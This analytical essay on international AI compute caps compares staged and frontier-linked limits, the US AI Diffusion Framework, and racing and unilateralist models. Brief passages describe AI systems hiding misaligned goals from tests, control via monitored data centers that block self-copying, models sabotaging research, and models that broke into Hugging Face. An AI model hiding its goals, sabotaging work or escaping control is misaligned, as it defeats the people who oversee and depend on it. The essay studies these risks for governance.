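Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder to disguise capabilities research as safety work, but it also restricts some useful safety work. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Under the cap, that project would compete for compute with training a stronger model. The same difficulty appears in Gan's model, where committing to a fixed share for safety before knowing how well safety research works has little downside unless that research also advances capability.

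The August proposal avoids the classification problem by letting a company count any research toward its safety minimum if it publishes all the code and results, with limited exceptions. The company then has little reason to count its best capabilities research, because competitors would get it too, and outsiders can spot gross violations. But any capabilities research that is published this way will reach followers immediately.

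A cap that covered only large training runs would make classification easier. Lifland objects that researchers would keep finding better methods while the runs waited for approval. This "software overhang" could produce a sudden jump in capability when regulators approved the next stage, and a rival could steal the methods in the meantime. Smaller steps would reduce the jump but require more decisions from regulators.

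### Deciding when to take the next step

Plan A says little about how governments would make those decisions. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while people use them. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want a ban because they test models before release and these models could change afterwards. The two presidents bargain, yell and threaten each other until China agrees to the ban. In general, a practice ends up banned if "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" consider it unsafe.

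The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement is supposed to replace this kind of contest with a procedure. Plan A also lets each country destroy the other's AI data centers, and the essay doubts that a government would accept that threat without knowing how disputes would be settled before either country attacked. One of Plan A's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and thought that even unstructured bargaining would be better than the present situation. That may be right, but it doesn't answer the objection that governments might refuse to sign.

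Most decisions would be less dramatic than the one in the story. A commenter in the forum discussion imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its model smoother to use. The model seems subtly smarter, but standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff and many complaints about other models, and by the time it makes progress on this one, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique. The commenter doubts that such regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. Under a staged cap, many small changes like this could take the world past the next stage without anyone approving it.

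Better tests would help only up to a point. Kokotajlo warns that a capable system with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, so the tests could look reassuring when the danger was greatest. Plan A therefore relies mainly on what it calls control during the pause. The models would be kept in guarded data centers with too little bandwidth to copy themselves out, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them. One author wrote in the forum discussion that if control proved inadequate for expert-level models, governments would have to pause at a lower level.

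Some proposals would set conditions in advance. The think tank IFP wants thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research, with resources moving elsewhere once a company crosses one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that optimists and pessimists agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* supports the idea but questions who would honor the agreement, since people have already rushed past several events they once considered obvious warnings.

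### Pressure to move on

In Plan A, the citizens' dividend depends on the supply of compute, and it rises from \$25,000 per person in 2033 to \$1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Voters getting that much richer during a pause would have less reason to demand smarter models, but they would also have strong reason to oppose a regulator who wanted to shut down chips because a test had gone badly.

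Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. He thinks people working with AI systems on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. In his view, the honest conclusion would probably be that superintelligence built with anything like current methods is far too dangerous, but people would push ahead anyway. He doesn't consider an attempt at Plan A hopeless, because an unusually competent and lucky world might see the warning signs and switch to a full shutdown.

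The authors have answered much of this in response to other critics. They consider a shutdown a serious alternative and say it might be better than Plan A. If researchers hadn't solved alignment within a couple of years at the expert level, the pause would go on for longer, and Kokotajlo says it could continue indefinitely. He also says he expects that the world will not solve these problems in time.

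This reply deals with slow progress better than with false confidence. If researchers know they have failed, they can extend the pause, but Soares worries about researchers who wrongly believe they have succeeded. An indefinite pause also conflicts with the authors' own reasons for raising the limit. If agreements decay and hidden projects need only a little over a decade, governments that stopped in 2035 would face growing pressure by the early 2040s to accept whatever answer they had.

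## Frontier-linked caps set relative to the most advanced model

A frontier-linked cap sets the limit by a formula based on the most advanced model at the time, so the limit rises when leading developers train a larger model. Governments don't have to agree on each new limit, as they do under a staged cap.

### A fraction of the frontier or a delay behind it

Let $F(t)$ be the compute of the largest training run that anyone has finished by time $t$. One version of the cap allows followers a fixed fraction $a$ of that:

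$$C(t) = a \times F(t)$$

The other allows them whatever the frontier had reached $d$ years earlier:

$$C(t) = F(t - d)$$

A cap set at a fraction of the largest run and a cap that follows the largest run after a delay are equivalent while the frontier grows at a steady rate. At fourfold growth a year, a cap at a tenth of the largest run keeps followers 20 months behind, and a one-year delay limits them to a quarter of the leader's compute. The two rules differ once the leader stops scaling up. In this table, the leader increases its largest run fourfold a year for three years and then pauses.

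| Year | Leader's largest run (FLOP) | Cap at a tenth | Cap with a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{26}$ | $10^{25}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 1 | $4 \times 10^{26}$ | $4 \times 10^{25}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| 2 | $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ | $4 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 3 (pause begins) | $6.4 \times 10^{27}$ | $6.4 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ |
| 4 | $6.4 \times 10^{27}$ | $6.4 \times 10^{26}$ | $6.4 \times 10^{27}$ |

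Under the fractional cap, followers always have a tenth of the leader's compute, so the gap grows from $9 \times 10^{25}$ to $5.8 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in three years. If the leader pauses, the gap stops growing, but followers can't close it. Under the delayed cap, followers catch up a year after the pause begins.

Followers' models would still improve during the pause because their methods would keep improving. If efficiency triples each year and new methods reach followers half a year late, followers held to a tenth of the leader's compute match its last model after 2.6 years, as in the earlier example of a tenfold advantage. Under the delay, the leader starts the pause with only 6.9 times followers' effective compute, and they catch up in about nine months because their legal compute is rising too. To protect a paused leader for longer, a regulator would have to keep lowering $a$, which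 would turn the rule into a falling cap.

A fraction $a$ below one makes sense only if the leader is exempt, because otherwise nobody could ever train a model larger than the largest existing one. A fraction above one limits how fast the frontier can grow. With $a = 2$ and $F$ updated yearly, the largest run could at most double each year, but any follower with enough chips could use the same allowance and catch up.

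Heim and Koessler raised the idea of tying the thresholds that trigger oversight to the compute of the largest model, setting them either equal to it or at a tenth of it. They thought regulators should still be able to override the formula.

### How many models are near the frontier

One reason to link a limit to the frontier is that the number of models above any fixed line keeps growing, and the regulator's workload grows with it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how fast. They projected the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years. Then they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten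 of the largest accounted for 90% of it. A thousand runs of the simulation gave these medians:

| Year | Total above $10^{25}$ FLOP at year's end | Total above $10^{26}$ FLOP at year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

Their 90% intervals are 103 to 306 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP and 45 to 148 above $10^{26}$ by the end of 2028, and 7 to 35 models near the frontier in that year.

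The contrast is clear but smaller than it looks, because the last column counts one year's releases while the other two are running totals. The number of models released each year above $10^{25}$ FLOP rises from about 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028.

The steady count near the frontier follows largely from the assumptions, though. Kumar and Manning set the largest run at between 5% and 50% of all training compute, so it grows in step with the total. Take 16%, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, and suppose that models near the frontier average 39% of the largest one's size, as they would if their sizes were spread evenly on the same scale. Their number is then

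$$\frac{0.90}{0.39 \times 0.16} \approx 14$$

however much total compute grows. The number would rise if many more developers could afford runs close to the largest. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats this as an open question. Its median forecast has 11 such models in 2030, with plausible extremes of 3 and 56.

The last column gives roughly the number of models that a cap at a tenth of the largest run would have forbidden each year, not counting the leader's own. The developers of those models would presumably have trained smaller ones that just fit under the cap.

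The forecasts for fixed thresholds look reasonable so far. Epoch AI expected about 30 models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027 and Kumar and Manning expected 24, though both used the same database. A separate Epoch AI list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, almost exactly halfway between Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. This is a weak test of their forecast, because about 30 of those models were already public when they published it. The list also leaves out 22 models that might be above the threshold.

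The list has five models from 2025 near the frontier, each with an estimated size of at least a tenth of the largest, xAI's Grok-3. It also has several more of unknown size, so the total is consistent with a forecast of 7 to 25 for the whole year. The list doesn't test the figures for the end of 2026.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The nearest legal precedent for a frontier-linked cap is an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office in January 2025. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies kept essentially unrestricted access to American AI chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained largely shut out. All other countries got a quota of chips. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, compares this middle tier to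 coach passengers on the same train as the allies.

The quotas were meant to let users in the middle tier "develop any AI models short of the frontier", in the rule's own words, which The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) quotes. A company there could apply for trusted status and a quota of its own. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put this at up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years. The quota was to rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, according to a schedule in IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, from an Indian defense think tank, so it must have started at about 40,000 chips. If each is roughly as fast as an H100, a 93-day run at 40% utilization would have reached

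$$40{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (8.0 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

Training Grok-3 took an estimated $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, so the company could have trained a model with 28% as much compute. By 2027 it could have used $10^{27}$ FLOP, but if the frontier had grown fourfold a year, that would have been only 14% of the largest run. The quota would then have worked like a cap set at a fraction of the frontier, with that fraction halving in two years. Because the government set the amounts in advance, the quota would have tracked the frontier only as well as the government had forecast it.

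*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a press release from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes another limit that scaled automatically. Trusted companies from the United States and allied countries could put at most 7% of their controlled chips in any one country outside that group. A company with a million chips could have placed 70,000 in any one such country, and its allowance would have grown with its total. This is in effect a fraction rule with $a = 0.07$, applied to hardware instead of training runs.

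The framework also restricted exports of model weights for closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Closed models are those whose developers keep the weights private. The framework exempted any that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, so the threshold would have risen whenever somebody released a sufficiently strong open-weight model. This makes sense for exports, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one.

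Like other export controls, the framework would have held other countries back without slowing the American leaders.

On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework, so there is no evidence on how well the quotas would have worked. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's auditor, found that the department had stopped enforcing the rule but had taken none of the steps needed to repeal it. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations at the time of the law firm Miller & Chevalier's review, *BIS Export Controls* (2026). The administration withdrew a planned replacement in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing*.

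### Doing AI research only with older models

A delay can also apply to how developers use their models. AI Futures Project suggests that companies do AI research and development only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A company could still train and sell its newest model, but it couldn't use that model to help build the next one.

Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year, fourfold from larger runs and threefold from better methods. A nine-month-old model is behind the newest by a factor of $12^{0.75} \approx 6.4$. If automated research raised the growth to a hundredfold a year, the factor would be 32. The rule therefore restricts companies more as progress accelerates. AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage because faster progress is more dangerous, and because people who doubt that AI will speed up research much have less reason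 to object. The delay would also postpone when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. The public would probably see each model before it started doing research inside the company.

To enforce this, auditors would have to judge whether a model's work counted as AI research. AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. It is also hard to define when the nine months start. If every change to a model's weights restarted the period, a small safety fix would bar the model from AI research for another nine months. If small changes didn't count, a company could keep training an "old" model on the outputs of its newest one.

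Whether the rule narrows a lead depends on whether the leader releases its models. Without the rule, a leader can do research with a model that nobody else has. Under the rule, if the leader releases each model within nine months of finishing it, followers can start using that model as a research assistant as soon as the leader legally can, provided the terms of service allow this. The leader would still have more chips for experiments. If the leader kept its models to itself, it would also keep its advantage in research assistants, because its nine-month-old model would be better than its followers' nine-month-old models.

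An age limit is also oddly strict on followers. If a follower is nine months behind the leader, its new model is about as good as one the leader is already allowed to use for research, but the follower has to wait nine months before using its own. A limit based on capability would treat the two models alike. AI Futures Project mentions this option and considers it more complicated.

If only the United States adopted the rule, American companies would do research with nine-month-old models while Chinese companies used their newest. If the American lead is four to eight months, as AI Futures Project estimates, the Chinese models would be one to five months ahead of those American companies used for research. China has fewer chips to run its models on, so it wouldn't necessarily overtake the United States, but American companies would lose much of their advantage from automated research.

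### Moving the reference point

A single model can greatly change the figure for $F$, and with it a frontier-linked cap. The largest pre-2025 run on the Epoch AI list is Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. When xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, a cap at a tenth of the largest run would have jumped ninefold, from $5 \times 10^{24}$ to $4.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A follower barred in January from training a model with as much compute as GPT-4 could have used twice that much by March. A regulator could reduce these jumps by using the third-largest run instead. In mid-2025 that was GPT-4.5, as far as anyone could estimate, which would have given a cap of $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

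The regulator would need audited figures. Epoch AI inferred many of its estimates from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models of known size. An error that large would turn a 10% cap into a 4.5% or 22% cap. Developers' own claims could be worse, since they are easy to exaggerate.

Secrecy causes the opposite problem. If $F$ counts only public models, a leader can hold followers back by hiding its largest run. Suppose it has secretly trained a model with $10^{28}$ FLOP and its largest public model took $10^{27}$. Followers would be limited to $10^{26}$ FLOP when the formula should allow them $10^{27}$. The regulator could count secret runs, but then anyone could work out how much compute the leader's hidden model took by dividing the cap by $a$. Rounding the cap would hide the exact figure but not a tenfold jump.

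A leader can also raise the reference point by cheating. Suppose a treaty limits leaders to $10^{27}$ FLOP and followers to a tenth of the largest run, and inspectors discover that a leader has used $10^{28}$. Read literally, the formula now lets every follower train at $10^{27}$ instead of $10^{26}$. Counting only legal runs would be better, even though it would limit followers to a hundredth of the compute the cheater used.

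A developer could pad even a legal run with useless computation. At MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars for $10^{24}$ FLOP, a pointless run of $10^{27}$ would cost around a billion, which is a lot to spend on raising other companies' limits. But under a speed limit with $a = 2$, the leader would also raise its own limit for the following year, which it might think worth the money.

Open weights are harder to deal with because nobody can recall them. Under the diffusion framework, a Chinese company could have loosened American export controls by publishing a strong enough model. That may be acceptable in an export rule, which only governs who gets models that already exist. But a training cap is supposed to stop certain models from being built. If it loosened in the same way, each dangerous model that somebody published would make it legal to train more like it.

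The largest training run may not produce the best model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 performed better than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI couldn't estimate the compute used for GPT-4.1 or for the reasoning models o1 and o3. A cap could refer to the most capable model instead, as the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk does according to Heim and Koessler. But the regulator would then have to compare models by testing them, which it can't do before they exist. The diffusion framework's exemption for weaker closed models has a similar problem, because a model can be weaker overall but better at hacking.

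Kumar and Manning point out that the choice between a fixed and a linked threshold depends partly on whether a model's danger comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. The danger of loss of control or help with building weapons comes mostly from absolute compute, which a cap at a tenth of the largest run does not limit. If the leaders' training runs reached a dangerous size and kept growing fourfold a year, followers could legally reach that size 20 months later. A government worried about these dangers would therefore also need a separate limit on the leaders.

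## The case that many developers near the ceiling are dangerous

Under a fixed or staged cap, dozens of developers could eventually have models close to the limit. The argument that this would be dangerous has four premises:

1. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, so the ceiling may be too high.
2. Each developer near the ceiling adds some chance of an accident, a theft, misuse or a violation of the cap.
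3. More developers are harder to monitor.
4. One failure can harm everyone.

If all four hold, the total risk grows with the number of developers near the ceiling.

### Adding up the risk

Suppose each of $n$ developers has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. They all get through the year with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the total risk is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{n}$$

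If $p$ is 1%, this comes to about 5% a year for 5 developers and 26% for 30, or 39% and 95% over ten years.

Nobody knows what $p$ is, and an absence of catastrophes won't reveal it soon. If $p$ were 1%, there would still be a 5% chance of 300 developer-years without a catastrophe. Thirty developers would therefore have to go about ten years without one before anyone could reject that figure at the usual 95% confidence level.

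Training runs may also be a better thing to count than developers if the danger is an accident during training. A leader with surplus chips can do many runs at the cap in the time a small follower does one, so merging thirty companies into five wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of runs. The number of companies matters more for decisions about whom to give a model to, and for theft, because each company has its own copy to guard.

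### A ceiling low enough to be safe

The best objection to the first premise is that if the ceiling is so low that no model trained at it could cause a catastrophe, $p$ is close to zero and thirty developers are about as safe as five. MIRI's cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP would probably have been low enough in 2025, when dozens of larger models were already in use without causing a catastrophe.

A fixed cap might not meet the condition for long, since models trained at the cap get better as methods improve. So the objection holds for a low cap that falls on time or comes with effective limits on research, but only temporarily for a fixed cap without such limits.

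Doubt about the ceiling also changes the arithmetic, because every developer faces the same ceiling. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is too high, in which case each developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Otherwise the risk is zero. Each developer's risk in the first year still averages 1%, but the total is now

$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.9^{n})$$

| | Independent risks of 1% | Shared doubt about the ceiling |
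|---|---|---|
| 5 developers, one year | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 30 developers, one year | 26% | 9.6% |
| 30 developers, ten years | 95% | 10% |

If the doubt is shared, the total risk can never exceed 10%, however many developers there are. The thirtieth developer adds only 0.05 percentage points to the first year's risk, compared with 0.75 if the risks are independent. Lowering the ceiling would therefore do far more good in the shared case than keeping the thirtieth developer out.

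If the ceiling is too high, having fewer developers near it would still give governments more time to notice near misses and lower it. The chance of a catastrophe in the first year would be 96% with thirty developers and 41% with five.

### A few careless developers

The simple formula also treats all developers alike. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic came first with only a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The grades cover safety practices, not the chance of an accident, but they suggest that developers differ a good deal. They also suggest that carelessness isn't confined to followers,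 since xAI failed and its Grok-3 was the largest known training run in mid-2025.

Suppose 25 of the 30 developers each have a yearly risk of 0.2% and the other five each have a risk of 5%. The average is still 1% and the total is still 26%. But removing the five careless developers cuts the total to 4.9%, while removing the 25 careful ones cuts it only to 23%. If regulators could instead bring the careless five up to the others' standard, the total for all 30 would be 5.8%.

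This is a good objection to limiting the number of developers as such, especially since having only a few would concentrate power. But it depends on regulators being able to tell who is careless before something goes wrong, which is harder when a developer has just reached the ceiling and has no track record.

### Whether close rivals cut corners

A close rival may also affect how careful a developer chooses to be. The evidence for this is mostly game theory. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise.

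A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. A high $\mu$ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. In the model, the teams are in a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead $\Delta$ over the second-best team:

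$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}, \text{ up to a maximum of } 1$$

If the leader were any safer, the second team would have a reason to take more risk and overtake it. At $e = 0.5$, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 80%, and a lead of 0.1 only 20%. The average lead is $\mu/(n+1)$, so it shrinks as teams join. A compute cap could also shrink the lead by removing the leader's compute advantage.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. At $e = 0.5$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

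| What each team knows | $\mu = 1$, 2 teams | $\mu = 1$, 5 teams | $\mu = 6$, 2 teams | $\mu = 6$, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 19% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but the result reverses when skill matters most and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. The race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Knowing rivals' capabilities as well as one's own makes the race more dangerous at $\mu = 6$, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts corners, but safer at $\mu = 1$ and this moderate level of enmity.

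Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, state $i$ beats state $j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}}$$

where $k$ is a state's score, $m$ is the decisiveness of the race, and $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning at $m = 5$ and 99% at $m = 50$. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety gains more.

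Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states compete less when they discover a wide gap in capability between themselves and a rival, but cut safety drastically when they discover a narrow one. In their main simulation, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until $m$ reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. Developers converging at a cap will rarely discover a wide gap, so openness about capabilities would probably calm them less than it calms the states in the model.

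They also considered races in which the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. Developers near a ceiling are in this position, since any of their models might do harm. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If the winner's and loser's safety matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows any capabilities, each chooses as little as 55% of the safety it would otherwise choose.

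The historical cases illustrate the model but don't test it. In the late 1950s, American officials couldn't check Soviet boasts about missile production and sped up their own program. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40.

In the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a moderately hostile country that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models competing firms and finds that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as their technologies become more similar, although firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments.

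*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts the chance of catastrophe at 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The 75% is an assumption from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the levels mean little, but the rise with more labs is informative. In Gan's model, adding labs doesn't change the total risk at any given research effort, but risk still rises because each lab races harder when it has more rivals. When each lab instead brings its own fixed hazard, labs can slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five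 labs.

These arguments assume that a developer can win something by going faster. A cap that stopped progress would leave much less to win. Gan's remedy is a common rule, which cuts the risk with three labs from 75% to 6%. The racing models are therefore mainly an argument against caps that leave a valuable prize within reach, either because the ceiling is too high or because methods keep improving beneath it.

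Even without a rule, close rivals don't always race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose capabilities may exceed a steadily rising safety threshold. The further the more capable firm is above the threshold, the more likely a disaster that ends both firms' profits. At low risk, the firms race. At high risk, the follower can race until it catches up, after which both pause unless they are already far above the threshold. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Catching up can therefore make restraint possible, but restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. The model has only two firms, and thirty would presumably find it much harder to watch one another.

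### Inspecting thirty developers

The third premise is clearly true if inspectors have a fixed budget. Suppose they can make 30 visits a year, and each visit has a 30% chance of catching a violation. If there are five developers, each gets six visits, and the chance of catching a given violator is $1 - 0.7^6 \approx 88\%$. If there are thirty, each gets one visit, and the chance falls to 30%. Governments could get it back to 88% by hiring six times as many inspectors. That would be cheap compared with the chips, but it might be harder to find that many people who understand the work.

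But developers don't need their own data centers. Barnett recommends that governments limit chip sales to small buyers and steer them to cloud services instead. Thirty developers could then rent from a handful of large sites, where inspectors would count compute. This answers much of the premise for training. However, one security flaw at a cloud company could expose several developers' models, so failures would be less independent.

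A compute cap helps less after someone has trained a dangerous model. Since no developer can prove that it has deleted every copy, Barnett thinks governments would have to monitor the developer's use of chips from then on and watch for stolen weights. They would have to do this for each developer that had such a model. If the developers were spread over more countries, more governments would also have to agree to the inspections.

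On the fourth premise, Barnett argues that a catastrophically dangerous model anywhere threatens every country. That is plausible for an AI that escapes human control and copies itself, or for one that helps somebody make a pandemic virus, but most failures are smaller. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 harmed another company but didn't cause a global disaster. The $p$ in the formula should count only failures that nobody can contain, and 1% a year may be far too high for those. Thirty developers would still cause about six times as much ordinary damage as five, but courts and regulators have ways of dealing with it.

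### The most optimistic developer decides

Even a careful developer that isn't racing anyone can make a bad decision. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, but any of whom can take a step alone. If the step is harmful, it will still be taken if just one member wrongly thinks it isn't. In one of their examples, probably only four governments knew the secret of the hydrogen bomb, and all of them had kept it, but *The Progressive* disagreed with the secrecy and published an article revealing it.

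In their model, the step has a true value $V$, and each member's estimate is $V$ plus a random error. If $V$ is negative, each member mistakenly approves with probability $p = 1 - F(-V)$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the errors. The chance that at least one of $n$ members approves is $1 - (1-p)^n$, the same formula as for accidents.

Suppose releasing a model would do harm equal to one standard deviation of the errors in developers' estimates of its value. If those errors are independent and normally distributed, each developer has a 16% chance of thinking the release is a good idea. The chance that at least one developer thinks so is 58% with five developers and 99.4% with thirty. No developer in this example is unusually reckless, and commercial motives would make a release more likely.

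A majority vote among the five would approve the release only 3% of the time. Developers could also correct for the problem without talking to each other, by releasing a model only if it looks clearly beneficial. In one version of the mathematical model, the best threshold is about half a standard deviation above zero for two developers and one standard deviation above zero for four. National licensing helps within a country, but the same problem then arises between countries, because the most optimistic government decides.

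The curse is weaker if developers rely on the same tests and so make the same mistakes. A broader objection is that independent action has often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that their principle of deferring to the group might not have improved history. Under that principle, Daniel Ellsberg apparently should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers. They reply that past societies may have suppressed dissent so strongly that the curse pushed them closer to the right balance. AI companies seem to face the opposite pressure, to release models quickly, so the historical record is weak evidence against collective decisions in AI, though it is better evidence against requiring a vote on every small release.

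### Many closed developers or one open release

A mistaken release matters more when the model's weights are open. A developer that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, add safeguards or withdraw the model, but one that releases the weights permanently gives up that control. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that open-weight models now lag only slightly behind closed ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

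With thirty closed developers, there are thirty sets of weights to protect and thirty companies deciding who may use a model. But a single open release gives the capability to everyone with enough chips to run it, even if only one developer is at the ceiling. The number of developers therefore affects misuse mainly by changing how soon one of them openly releases a dangerous model. If each has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, the first release comes after 4.4 years on average with five developers and 1.3 years with thirty. After that release, another company with an equally capable closed model adds little to the risk of misuse, though its new training runs still carry risks.

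A cap could remove much of this danger by allowing many developers to train at the ceiling but forbidding them to publish the weights. The main objection is that withholding weights also delays people who would use the model for defense. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assumes that if a model stays closed, sophisticated attackers get an adequate substitute after 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years. Under these assumptions, an open release would raise the chance of having the capability after one year by 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders. But it would raise the chance by nearly 100 points for opportunistic criminals, who have almost no way of getting a substitute.

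Commey chose these rates for illustration, and each of the four release policies he compares comes out best under some assumptions. The comparison also depends on the threat. Defenders can use an open model to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them, but the same model helps them much less to stop a new virus.

Publishing research findings is different from publishing weights, and it might reduce the danger from racing. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, which would restore part of the race. Publishing findings would also help developers in countries that hadn't accepted the cap.

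## The case that many developers near the ceiling are stabilizing

Anyone who wants fewer developers near the ceiling has to explain what would restrain the few that remain. Supporters of a wider spread think that rivals would do it. Their argument has four premises:

| Premise | Does it need a ceiling that holds? |
|---|---|
| A sole leader could seize lasting power or take risks for everyone | No, the danger is greatest without one |
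| Rivals with similar models can check one another | Yes, because the others may be unable to check a developer that gets well past it |
| A follower with a path to parity has more reason to accept a cap | Yes, because the path closes if the leader can move ahead again |
| Competition spreads the benefits and lets more outsiders study the systems | Partly, because without one competition also spreads dangerous capabilities |

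Without a ceiling, the argument shows that a sole leader is dangerous but not that thirty developers would be safe.

### Plan A's case for dozens of companies

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is the fullest current version of this case. In the plan, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders before anyone builds superintelligence. Kokotajlo said in a July 2026 interview (80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*) that this would follow naturally from open research and from slower progress, which the plan's moving ceiling enforces.

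His main reason is political. Once AI systems run most of the economy and the armed forces, whoever controls them will hold most of the power. AI Futures Project expects that if the present race continued and the winner somehow aligned its AI, a tiny group would control the world's only superintelligences for some months, which may be long enough to stop others from catching up. Kokotajlo says the winning country would have a strong reason to destroy its competitors' ability to catch up, and other countries might risk a war to prevent this. A country that expects to reach the same level has less reason to take that risk.

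Buying access to someone else's model gives people little protection. As AI Futures Project explains in *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, the developer can secretly train the model to favor somebody, and in a constitutional crisis the developer or its government can change whom the model obeys. Several similarly capable models would give people a choice. If a government spread propaganda through its country's AI, citizens could ask a foreign one, but only if the government let them, and China already blocks many foreign websites.

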